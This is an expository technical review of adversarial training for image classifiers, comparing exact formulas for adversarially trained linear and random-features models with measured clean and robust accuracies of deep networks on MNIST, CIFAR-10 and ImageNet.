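# Which predictions of exactly solvable linear models hold for adversarially trained deep networks

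## The solvable models and how their predictions can be tested on deep networks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, image classification, a change to the pixels that a person would not notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. The most common defence is adversarial training, which replaces each training input with the worst nearby version that can be found and fits the model to these altered inputs under their original labels. Models trained this way resist attack much better than ordinary ones, but they tend to be less accurate on unaltered inputs and often make far larger errors on attacked test inputs than on attacked training inputs.

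The behavior of adversarially trained deep networks is hard to explain because nobody can write down in advance which network the training will produce, although this is possible for linear models. Since about 2020, statisticians have derived exact formulas for the errors of adversarially trained linear models, and later for random-features models, which are simplified two-layer networks. The formulas show how the errors change as the attacker gets stronger, the training set larger or the model bigger. Only experiments can settle whether deep networks follow the same curves, and the comparison is not straightforward.

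### Adversarial training and its two errors

The usual formulation for deep networks comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. One first fixes the perturbations that the attacker may use, normally all vectors δ whose size in some norm is at most ε. The number ε is the budget. Training on examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) with loss L then means choosing the parameters θ that solve

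min over θ of the average over i of [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. Two norms matter in practice. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, while an ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each coordinate, so an attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly.

A trained model's clean error is its expected error on unperturbed test inputs. Its robust error is its expected error when an attacker perturbs each test input in the worst way within the budget. The theory papers call these standard risk and adversarial risk. In classification, the error is the probability of a wrong label; in regression, it is the mean squared difference between prediction and response. The training budget can differ from the test budget, and even a model trained without an adversary has a robust error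 at every test budget. The training budget that gives the lowest robust error at a given test budget is often not the test budget itself.

### The worst case in linear regression

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) studies one of the simplest nontrivial settings. Each input x has d independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the response is y = x·θ₀ plus Gaussian noise, where θ₀ is unknown. The model predicts x·θ and is scored by squared error. The adversary can change x by at most ε in ℓ2 norm.

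Here the inner maximisation has an exact solution. Fix θ and one training example, and write r = y − x·θ for the residual. A perturbation δ changes the residual to r − δ·θ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the product δ·θ cannot exceed ε‖θ‖ in absolute value, and it reaches that value when δ has full length ε and points along θ or directly against it. The adversary takes whichever of these two directions pushes the prediction further from y. The absolute residual then grows from |r| to |r| + ε‖θ‖, and the worst-case loss is

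(|y − x·θ| + ε‖θ‖)².

Suppose that y = 1, x·θ = 0.4, ‖θ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5. Without an attack, the residual is 0.6 and the squared loss is 0.36. The adversary lowers the prediction by 0.5, from 0.4 to −0.1, which makes the residual 1.1 and the loss 1.21.

Multiplying out the square gives r² + 2ε|r|‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖². The first term is the ordinary squared loss, and the last is the penalty on squared length used in ridge regression. The middle term is unusual because it penalizes a long θ more on examples that the model fits badly. Adversarial training of a linear model is therefore a form of shrinkage. Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved the same formula for any norm, with ‖θ‖ replaced by the dual norm. For an ℓ∞ budget, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and the solutions are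 sparse, much like those of the Lasso.

Their smallest example has one data point, with y = 1 and ‖x‖ = 1, and an ℓ2 budget ε. The best θ has the form ax, and its loss is (|1 − a| + ε|a|)². For any ε below 1, the minimum is at a = 1, where the model fits the clean point exactly. For any ε above 1, it is at a = 0. The solution therefore jumps when ε passes 1, whereas ridge regression would shrink a smoothly as its penalty grew.

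For Gaussian data the robust error on fresh inputs has a closed form as well. The residual on a test point is Gaussian with variance s² = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖², where σ² is the noise variance, and s² is the clean error. Averaging the worst-case loss over this distribution gives a robust error of

s² + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖s + ε²‖θ‖²,

where ε is now the test budget. (Javanmard and colleagues divide both errors by the dimension to keep them finite in their limit.) Both errors depend on θ only through two numbers, its distance from θ₀ and its own length. With ‖θ₀‖ = σ = 1 and a test budget of 0.5, even the true vector θ₀ has a robust error of about 2.05 against a clean error of 1. A slightly shorter vector would do better under attack and worse without one, which is where the linear model's conflict between clean and robust error begins.

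### From a random problem to a few equations

The remaining step is to find the θ that training produces, which depends on a random training set. Classical large-sample theory keeps d fixed while the number of examples n grows, so the estimate converges to its population value and the effects of scarce data disappear. The proportional limit keeps those effects by letting n and d grow together with the sample ratio n/d fixed. At n/d = 2, for example, there are always two examples per parameter, and the estimate remains noisy. Its distance from θ₀ and its suitably rescaled length still converge to deterministic values, because each combines a very large number of coordinates. Javanmard and colleagues ran gradient descent at d = 1000 and found errors already close to the limiting curves.

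The proof uses the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, a Gaussian comparison argument that extends an older inequality of Gordon's. After the inner maximisation, the training loss still contains the whole n × d random data matrix X. Adding auxiliary variables turns the minimisation into a min-max problem in which X appears only in the product uᵀXz, where z is the rescaled estimation error θ − θ₀ and u holds one auxiliary variable per example. Using the theorem, one can instead study a simpler problem in which ‖z‖ g·u + ‖u‖ h·z replaces that product, where g and h are random Gaussian vectors. This reduces the number of random values from nd to n + d. One can then optimise over the directions of z and u by hand, and the remaining sums over coordinates converge to averages. For linear regression, the result is a deterministic min-max problem in five scalar variables. Its single solution gives the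 distance and the length, and hence both errors.

Two groups carried out the corresponding analysis for classification with labels +1 and −1. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, studied inputs drawn from two Gaussians, one per class, with opposite means. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, studied the same mixture and also models in which the label depends on x·θ₀, as in logistic regression. In both papers the loss ℓ is a decreasing function of the margin y(x·θ), which is positive when the prediction is right. The worst perturbation lowers every margin by ε‖θ‖*, where ‖θ‖* is the dual norm of θ, so the loss becomes ℓ(y(x·θ) − ε‖θ‖*). The journal version, Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2023), *Asymptotic Behavior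 of Adversarial Training in Binary Linear Classification*, explains that this extension was not routine because adversarial training is itself a min-max problem, to which the comparison theorem does not obviously apply, and because the norm penalty is inside the loss instead of added to it. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) concerns the exact course of training under stochastic gradient descent, whereas the earlier papers describe only the end point.

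Linear models have one defect that matters a great deal for a comparison with deep networks. Their parameter count equals the input dimension, so nobody can enlarge the model without changing the data. The random-features model removes this defect. It computes

f(x) = θ₁σ(w₁·x) + … + θ_N σ(w_N·x),

where σ is a nonlinear activation function and the vectors w₁, …, w_N are random directions, drawn once and then left alone. Training changes only the output weights θ. This makes the model a two-layer network with a frozen first layer, and N can vary while d and n stay put. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, analysed its adversarial training in the limit where N, n and d all grow in proportion. The nonlinearity spoils the simple formula for the inner maximum; Taheri and colleagues had named this as the reason why the extension would be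 difficult. Hassani and Javanmard found a closed form that becomes exact only in the limit, and then showed that the robust error matches that of a linear model on Gaussian features with the same correlations.

### Attacking a deep network

Most of the experiments on deep networks use MNIST or CIFAR-10. MNIST holds 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships, and the standard split uses 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total.

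In a deep network the inner maximisation has no formula, so experimenters search for a solution, and the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point in the allowed region around the image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For an ℓ∞ budget, it then moves every pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and brings the result back into the allowed region if necessary. The attacker repeats this for a set number of steps, often from several starting points, and keeps the result with the highest loss. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. One full-length step in the right direction gives the exact worst case for the linear models above, but not for a deep network, because the gradient changes along the way.

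PGD can miss perturbations that fool the network, so the robust error it measures is a lower bound on the true one, and the tightness of that bound depends on how well PGD searches. Mądry and colleagues tried to gauge the tightness by restarting PGD 100,000 times on single images from both collections. The searches ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. This evidence covers only gradient-based attacks, and they conceded that isolated perturbations with a much higher loss could exist.

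Their best MNIST network was more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate, so the robust errors were roughly 11% and 54%. According to a secondary summary, Papernotes' *PGD Adversarial Training*, the CIFAR-10 figure is for 20 PGD steps at a budget of 8 (on a 0 to 255 scale), and the MNIST figure is for 100 steps with 20 restarts.

### Why budgets do not convert

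Perturbation budgets in theory papers, such as 0.5 or 1, should not be compared directly with those in vision papers, such as 8/255. In the linear model with ‖θ₀‖ = 1, the signal x·θ₀ has a standard deviation of 1, so an ℓ2 perturbation of length ε = 0.5 along θ₀ moves the output of the true predictor by half the signal's standard deviation. The input has a length of about √d, or about 55.4 at d = 3072, so the perturbation is only 0.9% of the input's length. Such a small perturbation can change the output this much because all of the signal lies in one direction out of 3,072, and the adversary can use the whole budget in that direction.

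The usual CIFAR-10 budget allows each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing all 3,072 values by that amount produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.031 × 55.4, or about 1.74. The strength of attacks on deep networks and on the linear model cannot be compared by length alone, even though 1.74 is about three and a half times the linear model's 0.5. In a linear model with 3,072 independent inputs of unit variance and a true vector of length 1 with equal weight on every coordinate, a budget of 8/255 would let the attacker shift the output by 1.74 standard deviations of the signal. A classifier that had learned the true rule perfectly would still fail on about 92% of inputs, whereas the CIFAR-10 network failed on 54%, even with ten classes to tell apart.

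Part of the explanation is presumably that images, unlike independent noise, have neighbouring pixels that vary together and most of their variance in a few directions. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) found that, in a linear model, the probability that a harmful perturbation exists within a fixed budget fell as they concentrated more of the input variance in a few directions, with the true signal along the strongest.

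The theory also rescales the attacker's budget with the dimension d. Under a fixed ℓ∞ budget, the attacker's effect on a linear model with spread-out weights grows like √d, so Taheri and colleagues divide the budget by √d to keep attack and signal of the same order. Vilucchio and colleagues give the corresponding rule for other norms. A budget that shrinks faster than this rule as d grows ends up having no effect, and one that shrinks more slowly ends up flipping every label. A theoretical ε is therefore defined relative to a limit in which d grows, whereas CIFAR-10 has a single fixed dimension.

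The linear model and vision experiments also differ in what the adversary can do, and rescaling by dimension does not remove this difference. Experimenters in computer vision assume that a perturbation within the budget leaves the true label unchanged; for example, a photograph of a cat with slightly altered pixels still shows a cat. The adversary in the standard linear model can push an input along θ₀ and so change the true label, which is how a perfect classifier can fail on 92% of inputs in the calculation above. Vilucchio and colleagues separate the two cases by allowing only perturbations at right angles to the true vector, which they call consistent. For noiseless labels and an ℓ2 budget, this restriction has the same effect on robust error as multiplying the budget by the sine of the angle between the learned vector and the true one. This factor is 0.87 when the correlation between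 the two vectors is 0.5, and 0.44 when it is 0.9. The conversion between the two kinds of attack therefore depends on how well the model has learned, so it changes along the curves to be compared.

### What counts as a test

The formulas therefore cannot predict the ε at which a deep network's clean error will begin to rise, or by how many percentage points it will rise. The direction of an effect or the shape of a curve may carry over, for example that an error rises with the training budget or peaks at an intermediate training set size. A prediction counts as seen in deep networks when the corresponding measured curve has the predicted direction or shape and the measurement meets some conditions.

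A test of a prediction should vary the quantity the prediction is about and hold the others fixed. For parameter count, this means training wider and narrower networks on the same images, with the same budgets and stopping rule. Comparing a small network from one paper with a large one from another is not enough, because they usually differ in more than size. For data, it means training on subsets of one training set. Removing examples lowers n/d and raises the parameter ratio N/n at the same time in any model, so this experiment alone cannot show which ratio caused the change. Raising the training budget at a fixed test budget produces a different curve from raising both together, and authors do not always make clear which they have plotted. The stopping rule matters because most of the formulas describe the exact minimiser of the training loss, whereas practitioners often stop training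 well before the network reaches it.

Each prediction has to be tied to a specific model, because a deep network that departs from one model's curve may be following another's. Regression with a squared loss and classification with a hinge loss are both exactly solvable, but they do not always agree. Javanmard and colleagues found that the clean error of regression peaks as data are added, whereas Taheri and colleagues found that errors under the hinge loss only fall. Predictions also depend on the norm that limits the attack. In the classification model of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, when data are scarce enough that a linear rule can separate the classes even under attack, adversarial training leaves clean accuracy unchanged under an ℓ2 budget but lowers it under an ℓ∞ budget.

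Finally, the attack at test time must be strong enough to measure robust error. It needs at least many gradient steps and full access to the network, and preferably several restarts. A weak attack underestimates every network's robust error. This matters here because the size of the underestimate can differ between networks. For example, a network trained against single-step attacks may resist those attacks and little else. If the underestimate grows with the quantity on the horizontal axis, the measured curve can slope the wrong way.

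## Clean error as the training budget grows

The shrinkage that adversarial training applies to a linear model biases the estimate. With few examples, the shrinkage can make up for this bias by making the estimate less noisy. With unlimited examples, the estimate has no such noise, so any increase in clean error comes entirely from resisting the attack. Javanmard and colleagues computed this increase for their regression model by finding the Pareto frontier, the set of all pairs of clean and robust error at which neither error can fall unless the other rises. No linear predictor can get below this frontier, however much data or computing power is used to train it.

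### The cost of shrinkage with unlimited data

Every predictor on the frontier is a shrunken copy of the true vector, θ = aθ₀ with a between 0 and 1. Since only the length of θ and its distance from θ₀ matter, the best vector of a given length is the one closest to θ₀, which points in the same direction. With signal and noise both equal to one, the clean error is then 1 + (1 − a)², and the robust error at budget ε is

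1 + (1 − a)² + 2√(2/π) · εa√(1 + (1 − a)²) + ε²a².

Minimising this over a, numerically, gives the predictor with the lowest robust error at each budget.

| Budget ε | Best a | Clean error | Excess over 1 | Robust error | Robust error of θ₀ itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.23 | 0.23 | 1.76 | 2.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 1.97 | 2.76 |
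| 0.89 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.20 |

With unlimited data, adversarial training minimises this robust error with ε set to the training budget. The third column therefore also shows how clean error changes with the training budget.

Clean error rises slowly at first because θ₀ has the lowest clean error of all predictors, and the error curve is flat at its minimum. Shrinking θ₀ by a small fraction b adds only b² to the clean error but reduces the error under attack in proportion to b. For small budgets the best b is about 0.8ε, so the excess clean error is about 0.64ε², and doubling the budget quadruples it. At larger budgets it grows faster, increasing by a factor of 4.8 between ε = 0.25 and ε = 0.5.

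Clean error rises until ε = √π/2, or about 0.89, where a reaches zero, and it rises most steeply just before that point. A predictor that ignores its input is immune to attack, and its squared error is the variance of y, which is 2. Increasing a slightly from zero lowers the squared error at a rate of 2 and raises the attack term at a rate of 4ε/√π. From ε = √π/2 onwards, the second rate is at least as large as the first, so the best a stays at zero and clean error stays at 2.

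### Two kinds of steepening

The claim that the trade-off gets steeper can mean that each added unit of training budget raises clean error more than the last, as in the curve just described. It can also mean that, at a fixed test budget, clean error rises more for each unit that robust error falls.

In the linear model with a test budget of 0.5, shrinking θ₀ to aθ₀ at first raises clean error and lowers robust error. Reducing a from 1 to 0.9 raises clean error by 0.01 and lowers robust error by 0.114, so the ratio of the rise to the drop is about 0.09. Reducing a from 0.7 to 0.6 raises clean error by 0.07 and lowers robust error by only 0.030, a ratio of 2.3. The ratio grows without limit as a falls toward 0.52, and below that value both errors rise.

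Finding that each successive unit of reduction in adversarial error adds more clean error is weak evidence for the linear model. Both errors are convex functions of θ, and the same pattern appears on the trade-off frontier of any two convex objectives with different minimisers. The curve of clean error against training budget is a more specific prediction. It is also easier to measure, because clean accuracy requires no attack at test time and so does not depend on how well PGD finds adversarial examples.

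### Clean accuracy when only the budget changes

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues to train a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, each at several budgets. A ResNet is a deep network in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. MadryLab's *robustness*, a Python library from the same group, includes larger networks, 50-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column of the table gives the clean accuracy lost between successive budgets, in percentage points per unit of budget.

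| Networks | Training budgets | Clean accuracy (%) | Points lost per unit of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ (Tsipras and colleagues) | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 99.31, 99.36, 98.99, 97.37 | −0.05, 0.37, 1.62 (per 0.1) |
| MNIST, ℓ2 (Tsipras and colleagues) | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 99.31, 99.41, 99.24, 97.79 | −0.2, 0.2, 1.5 (per 1) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ (Tsipras and colleagues) | 0, 2, 4, 8 (/255) | 92.20, 89.64, 86.54, 79.57 | 1.3, 1.6, 1.7 (per 1/255) |
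| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 (Tsipras and colleagues) | 0, 0.08, 0.31, 1.25 | 92.20, 91.77, 88.38, 75.75 | 5.5, 14.4, 13.4 (per 1) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 (MadryLab) | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 95.25, 92.77, 90.83, 81.62 | 9.9, 7.8, 18.4 (per 1) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ (MadryLab) | 0, 4, 8 (/255) | 76.13, 62.42, 47.91 | 3.4, 3.6 (per 1/255) |

As predicted, clean accuracy fell with every increase in the budget, except for gains of 5 or 10 test images out of 10,000 at the smallest budgets on MNIST. In all six series, it also fell more per unit of budget over the last step than over the first.

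The acceleration is much weaker than in the linear model, except on MNIST, where the clean accuracy curve is flat at first and then bends down sharply, much as the formula predicts. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget, the total loss of clean accuracy was 2.6 points at 2/255, 5.7 at 4/255 and 12.6 at 8/255. Each doubling of the budget therefore slightly more than doubled the loss, whereas the linear model would at least quadruple it. The ImageNet losses, 13.7 and 28.2 points, are almost exactly proportional to the budget. Two of the series are not consistently convex. These irregularities may mean little, because each figure appears to come from a single training run, and MadryLab reused the settings of standard training without tuning them. Its ImageNet network for budget zero is also PyTorch's pretrained model, so the first drop on ImageNet may partly reflect other differences in training.

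Part of the mismatch probably comes from comparing squared error with a count of wrong labels. In linear classification without label noise, a vector at angle φ to the true one misclassifies a share φ/π of inputs, so error grows in proportion to the angle. In regression, the increase in error is proportional to the square of the distance from θ₀. If adversarial training tilts a classifier roughly in proportion to the budget, the loss of accuracy will look more like a straight line than the regression curve.

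None of the series reaches the flat end of the curve. Even at 8/255, the ImageNet network classifies 48% of images correctly, whereas guessing would give 0.1%. Tsipras and colleagues used much larger perturbations, such as 0.125 per pixel value on CIFAR-10, but only to make pictures showing what the networks respond to. They considered training at such budgets impossible because the perturbations could change what the image shows.

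How much a given training budget raises clean error also depends on the amount of training data, and with very few examples it can lower clean error instead.

### The price at a fixed test budget

The MadryLab networks for CIFAR-10 also have higher clean error when trained with larger budgets. The library lists each network's accuracy at several test budgets, and the figures below are for PGD with 100 steps and an ℓ2 budget.

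| Training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | At test budget 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25 | 7.34 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 92.77 | 81.19 | 62.13 | 20.66 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 90.83 | 82.31 | 70.11 | 40.22 | 4.97 |
| 1 | 81.62 | 75.53 | 68.61 | 52.61 | 18.05 |

At a test budget of 0.5, the first increase in the training budget lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raises robust accuracy by 62, a loss of 0.04 clean points per robust point gained. The second lowers clean accuracy by 1.9 points and raises robust accuracy by 8, a loss of 0.24 per point. The third lowers clean accuracy by 9.2 points and robust accuracy by 1.5. The linear model has the same turning point, beyond which more shrinkage increases both errors.

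Two results do not fit the unlimited-data formula. At a test budget of 0.25, the network trained at 0.5 beats the one trained at 0.25, although in the formula the best training budget always equals the test budget. In the last column, the clean accuracy lost per point of robust accuracy gained falls from 5.4 points on the first step to 0.4 on the second, instead of rising. Accuracy is not a convex function of the weights, and against a very strong attack a slightly more robust network still misclassifies nearly every image. The loss per robust point can start to rise only once the training budget is large enough for the network to classify some attacked images correctly.

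Tsipras and colleagues tested whether adversarial training lowers clean accuracy only because every training image is perturbed. They left half of each batch unperturbed, and clean accuracy was still lower than with standard training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this mixed training gave 84.72% clean and 37.56% robust accuracy, compared with 92.20% and 0.00% for standard training and 79.57% and 41.93% for full adversarial training. Moving from standard to mixed training therefore lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points for each point of robust accuracy gained, and moving from mixed to full adversarial training lowered it by about 1.2. At 4/255 the corresponding figures were 0.07 and 0.8.

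These networks, however, were not on a frontier in the sense of Javanmard and colleagues. At the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the MadryLab ResNet-50 reaches 87.03% clean and 53.29% robust accuracy, both well above the smaller ResNet's. A 2019 network that Carmon and colleagues trained with additional unlabelled images reaches 59.53% robust accuracy at this budget on RobustBench, a public benchmark that tests networks with a standard suite of attacks called AutoAttack. In the linear model with unlimited data, the frontier moves only if the signal, the noise or the attack changes. On CIFAR-10, a different network or more data can raise both accuracies at once, so the measured loss of clean accuracy at a given budget cannot depend on the images alone.

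### Noise and label changes in the linear model

In the regression formula, the conflict begins as soon as ε exceeds zero because of noise. Without noise (σ = 0), the true vector θ₀ fits every clean point exactly. Shrinking it by a fraction b creates a residual, which under attack adds a term proportional to bε. At small budgets this term cancels the benefit of shrinkage, so θ₀ remains the best predictor and clean error stays at zero until ε reaches √(2/π), or about 0.80. Above that budget, clean error rises quickly. The best a is already 0.5 at ε = 1, and it is zero from ε = 1.25.

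Label changes are the more basic cause of the rise in clean error. Suppose the adversary can only perturb inputs at right angles to θ₀. These perturbations change neither the true response nor the output of θ₀ or any shrunken copy of it. The true vector θ₀ then has the lowest clean and robust error at every budget, with or without noise, and the increases in clean error of 0.05, 0.23 and 1 disappear.

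The argument from shrinkage does not carry over directly to classification, because multiplying θ by a positive number changes no predicted label. The two errors can still conflict if some features are more exposed to the attack than others, and Tsipras and colleagues built such an example. One feature equals the label y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Another d features are Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is of order 1/√d. Each of these predicts almost nothing alone, but for η = 3/√d their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An ℓ∞ adversary with budget 2η can shift all of their means from ηy to −ηy, so they look exactly like features of the other class. So small a budget hardly changes the strong feature, whose values are ±1.

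They proved that under this attack any classifier, linear or not, with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate on both clean and attacked inputs. More training data would not raise the limit set by the theorem.

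The theorem concerns budgets of 2η and above, but the same model also gives the clean error at smaller budgets. At a budget ε below η, the worst attack reduces the mean of each weak feature from η to η − ε, so the linear classifier with the lowest robust error relies more on the strong feature. With η = 3/√d and large d, its clean error is about 0.05% at ε = 0, 0.1% at half of η, 0.8% at three quarters, 4.9% at nine tenths and 5% from ε = η onwards. The error accelerates and then levels off, as in the regression curve, but through a different mechanism. The MNIST results in the table resemble the beginning of this curve. Tsipras and colleagues also found the model's mechanism in a linear classifier for the digits 5 and 7. After adversarial training, it put no weight on pixels whose correlation with the label was below a threshold set by the budget, while the standard classifier used even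 very weakly correlated pixels.

### Whether image classes are close enough to force a conflict

Whether any of this applies to photographs depends on how close the classes are. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2020) describes the simplest case in which robustness and accuracy must conflict, where two clean examples of different classes lie within ε of each other. A classifier can then be robust at one of them only by misclassifying the other.

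Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this happens in real image collections. For each image they found the nearest image of a different class, measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel value. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212 within the training set and 0.220 between test and training images, while the usual budget is 0.031. On MNIST the smallest distance within the training set was 0.737. They used a budget of 0.1 there, and the distance is also more than twice the budget of 0.3 at which Tsipras and colleagues saw clean accuracy drop. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094 for a budget of 0.031, after they removed three bad examples out of 73,257, including a duplicate image with conflicting labels.

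If classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier that is robust to every perturbation of size r exists. One such classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An unperturbed image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from all others. A perturbation of size r changes each distance by at most r, so the image stays within r of its own class and at least r from every other. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual budget. The result does not apply to the example of Tsipras and colleagues, in which the classes overlap because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and a Gaussian feature can take any value under either label.

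However, the theorem is about whole classes, while the measurements cover only the images in the collections. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. A more serious limitation is that the classifier in the proof depends on the full extent of every class, so nobody can construct it from a finite training set. The obvious substitute, which copies the label of the nearest training image, is a different classifier.

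Tsipras and colleagues also anticipated part of this argument. They allowed that an accurate and robust classifier may exist for a given benchmark, with humans as the usual example, but pointed out that a network could still rely on fragile features for its clean accuracy. Adversarial training would stop the network from using those features, and accuracy would fall even though nothing in the data made this necessary. Class separation does not refute this version of the argument, because it only rules out the claim that no classifier could be both accurate and robust at the usual budgets.

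### What remains when the attack must preserve the label

If perturbing a photograph does not change its true class, the adversary in the linear model should be restricted in the same way. Vilucchio and colleagues do this for classification with consistent attacks. For noiseless labels and an ℓ2 budget, the restriction amounts to multiplying the budget by the sine of the angle between the learned and true vectors. They also prove that the robust error under this restriction is at least the unrestricted robust error times the same sine. At least 87% of the error therefore remains when the correlation between the two vectors is 0.5, and at least 44% when it is 0.9.

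Their formula also gives the errors themselves. The table lists them for independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance and an ℓ2 attack that, when unrestricted, can move the classifier's output by half a standard deviation.

| Correlation with the true vector | Clean error | Robust error, any perturbation | Robust error, right angles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 54.6% | 51.7% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 40.6% | 24.5% |
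| 0.99 | 4.5% | 38.3% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 38.3% | 0% |

A poor classifier is almost as vulnerable under the restriction as without it. As the classifier improves, the unrestricted robust error levels off at 38%, because that share of inputs lies close enough to the true boundary for the adversary to move them across it. The restricted error goes to zero together with the clean error. The last column is somewhat too favourable, because it covers only perturbations at right angles, and an adversary could also preserve the label by moving an input towards the true boundary without crossing it. The bottom entry is still correct, since a perfect classifier would withstand those attacks too.

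In this model, a better-aligned vector lowers both errors in either column, so the two do not conflict. When attacks must preserve the label, the remaining vulnerability comes entirely from imperfect learning. Vilucchio and colleagues note that with finite data even the best possible estimator is somewhat misaligned, so some label-preserving attacks always succeed, though fewer do as the training set grows.

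Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that something similar holds for deep networks. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of those attacked with 10-step PGD at a budget of 0.031. It was therefore both accurate and robust on the images it had seen, as class separation allows. On test images, its accuracy was 83.5% on clean images and 43.5% on attacked ones. The standard network reached 93.8% on clean test images, so nearly all of the loss in clean accuracy came from poorer generalization to test images.

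Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training, raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy on SVHN from 91.7% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. Since both measures improved at the same training budget, the network without dropout was not on the frontier between clean and robust accuracy. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs, reached 94.1% clean and 62.4% robust accuracy with dropout, while the standard network with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy. The effect on CIFAR-10 was smaller. Plain adversarial training gained 1.7 points of clean accuracy with dropout, while its robust accuracy stayed about the same. The best clean accuracy of any robust method with dropout was 86.4%, still more than seven points below standard training.

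*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. It uses networks whose output provably cannot change faster than their input, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy instead of an estimate from attacks. The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect, since nobody has trained a CIFAR-10 network that loses no clean accuracy at 8/255. On present evidence, clean error rises with the training budget in both the linear model and deep networks, but the cause in the linear model with unlimited data, a true rule that is itself open to attack, does not explain the size of the loss on photographs.

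## Adversarial against standard training when data are scarce or plentiful

With a finite training set, standard training gives a noisy estimate, and the shrinkage from adversarial training can bring it closer to the truth. Javanmard and colleagues computed clean error as a function of the training budget ε at several ratios of samples to dimensions (n/d) and checked the curves on simulated data. At every ratio below one that they plotted, small and moderate budgets lowered clean error, and the drop was steeper at ratios closer to one. Above one, the benefit faded as the ratio grew. At n/d = 10, clean error barely changed near ε = 0 and then rose rapidly.

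The linear model therefore predicts that, at the same sample size, adversarial training gives lower clean error than standard training when data are scarce and higher clean error when data are plentiful.

### How much noise there is to remove

The size of the benefit depends on the baseline. Javanmard and colleagues used unregularised least squares. When n/d is below one, many vectors fit the training data exactly. The natural baseline is then the shortest of them, which adversarial training also approaches as its budget goes to zero.

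In the proportional limit, with ‖θ₀‖ = σ = 1 and q = n/d, the clean error of both baselines has a simple formula. When q is above one, the error of least squares exceeds the unavoidable error of 1 by 1/(q − 1). When q is below one, the error of the shortest exact fit exceeds it by (1 − q) + q/(1 − q). The term 1 − q is the share of θ₀ that lies in directions no training input covers, and q/(1 − q) comes from fitting the noise in the responses. The noise term grows without limit as q approaches one, because an exact fit needs huge coefficients in directions the data barely cover.

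| n/d | Excess clean error without regularisation | Excess clean error with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 9.10 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

A predictor that ignores its input has an excess error of 1. Unregularised training has a larger excess error whenever n/d is below 2, so even a budget large enough to shrink θ to zero would lower clean error there. At n/d = 10, least squares is only 0.11 above the unavoidable error, so shrinkage has little noise to remove and the bias it adds soon outweighs the gain.

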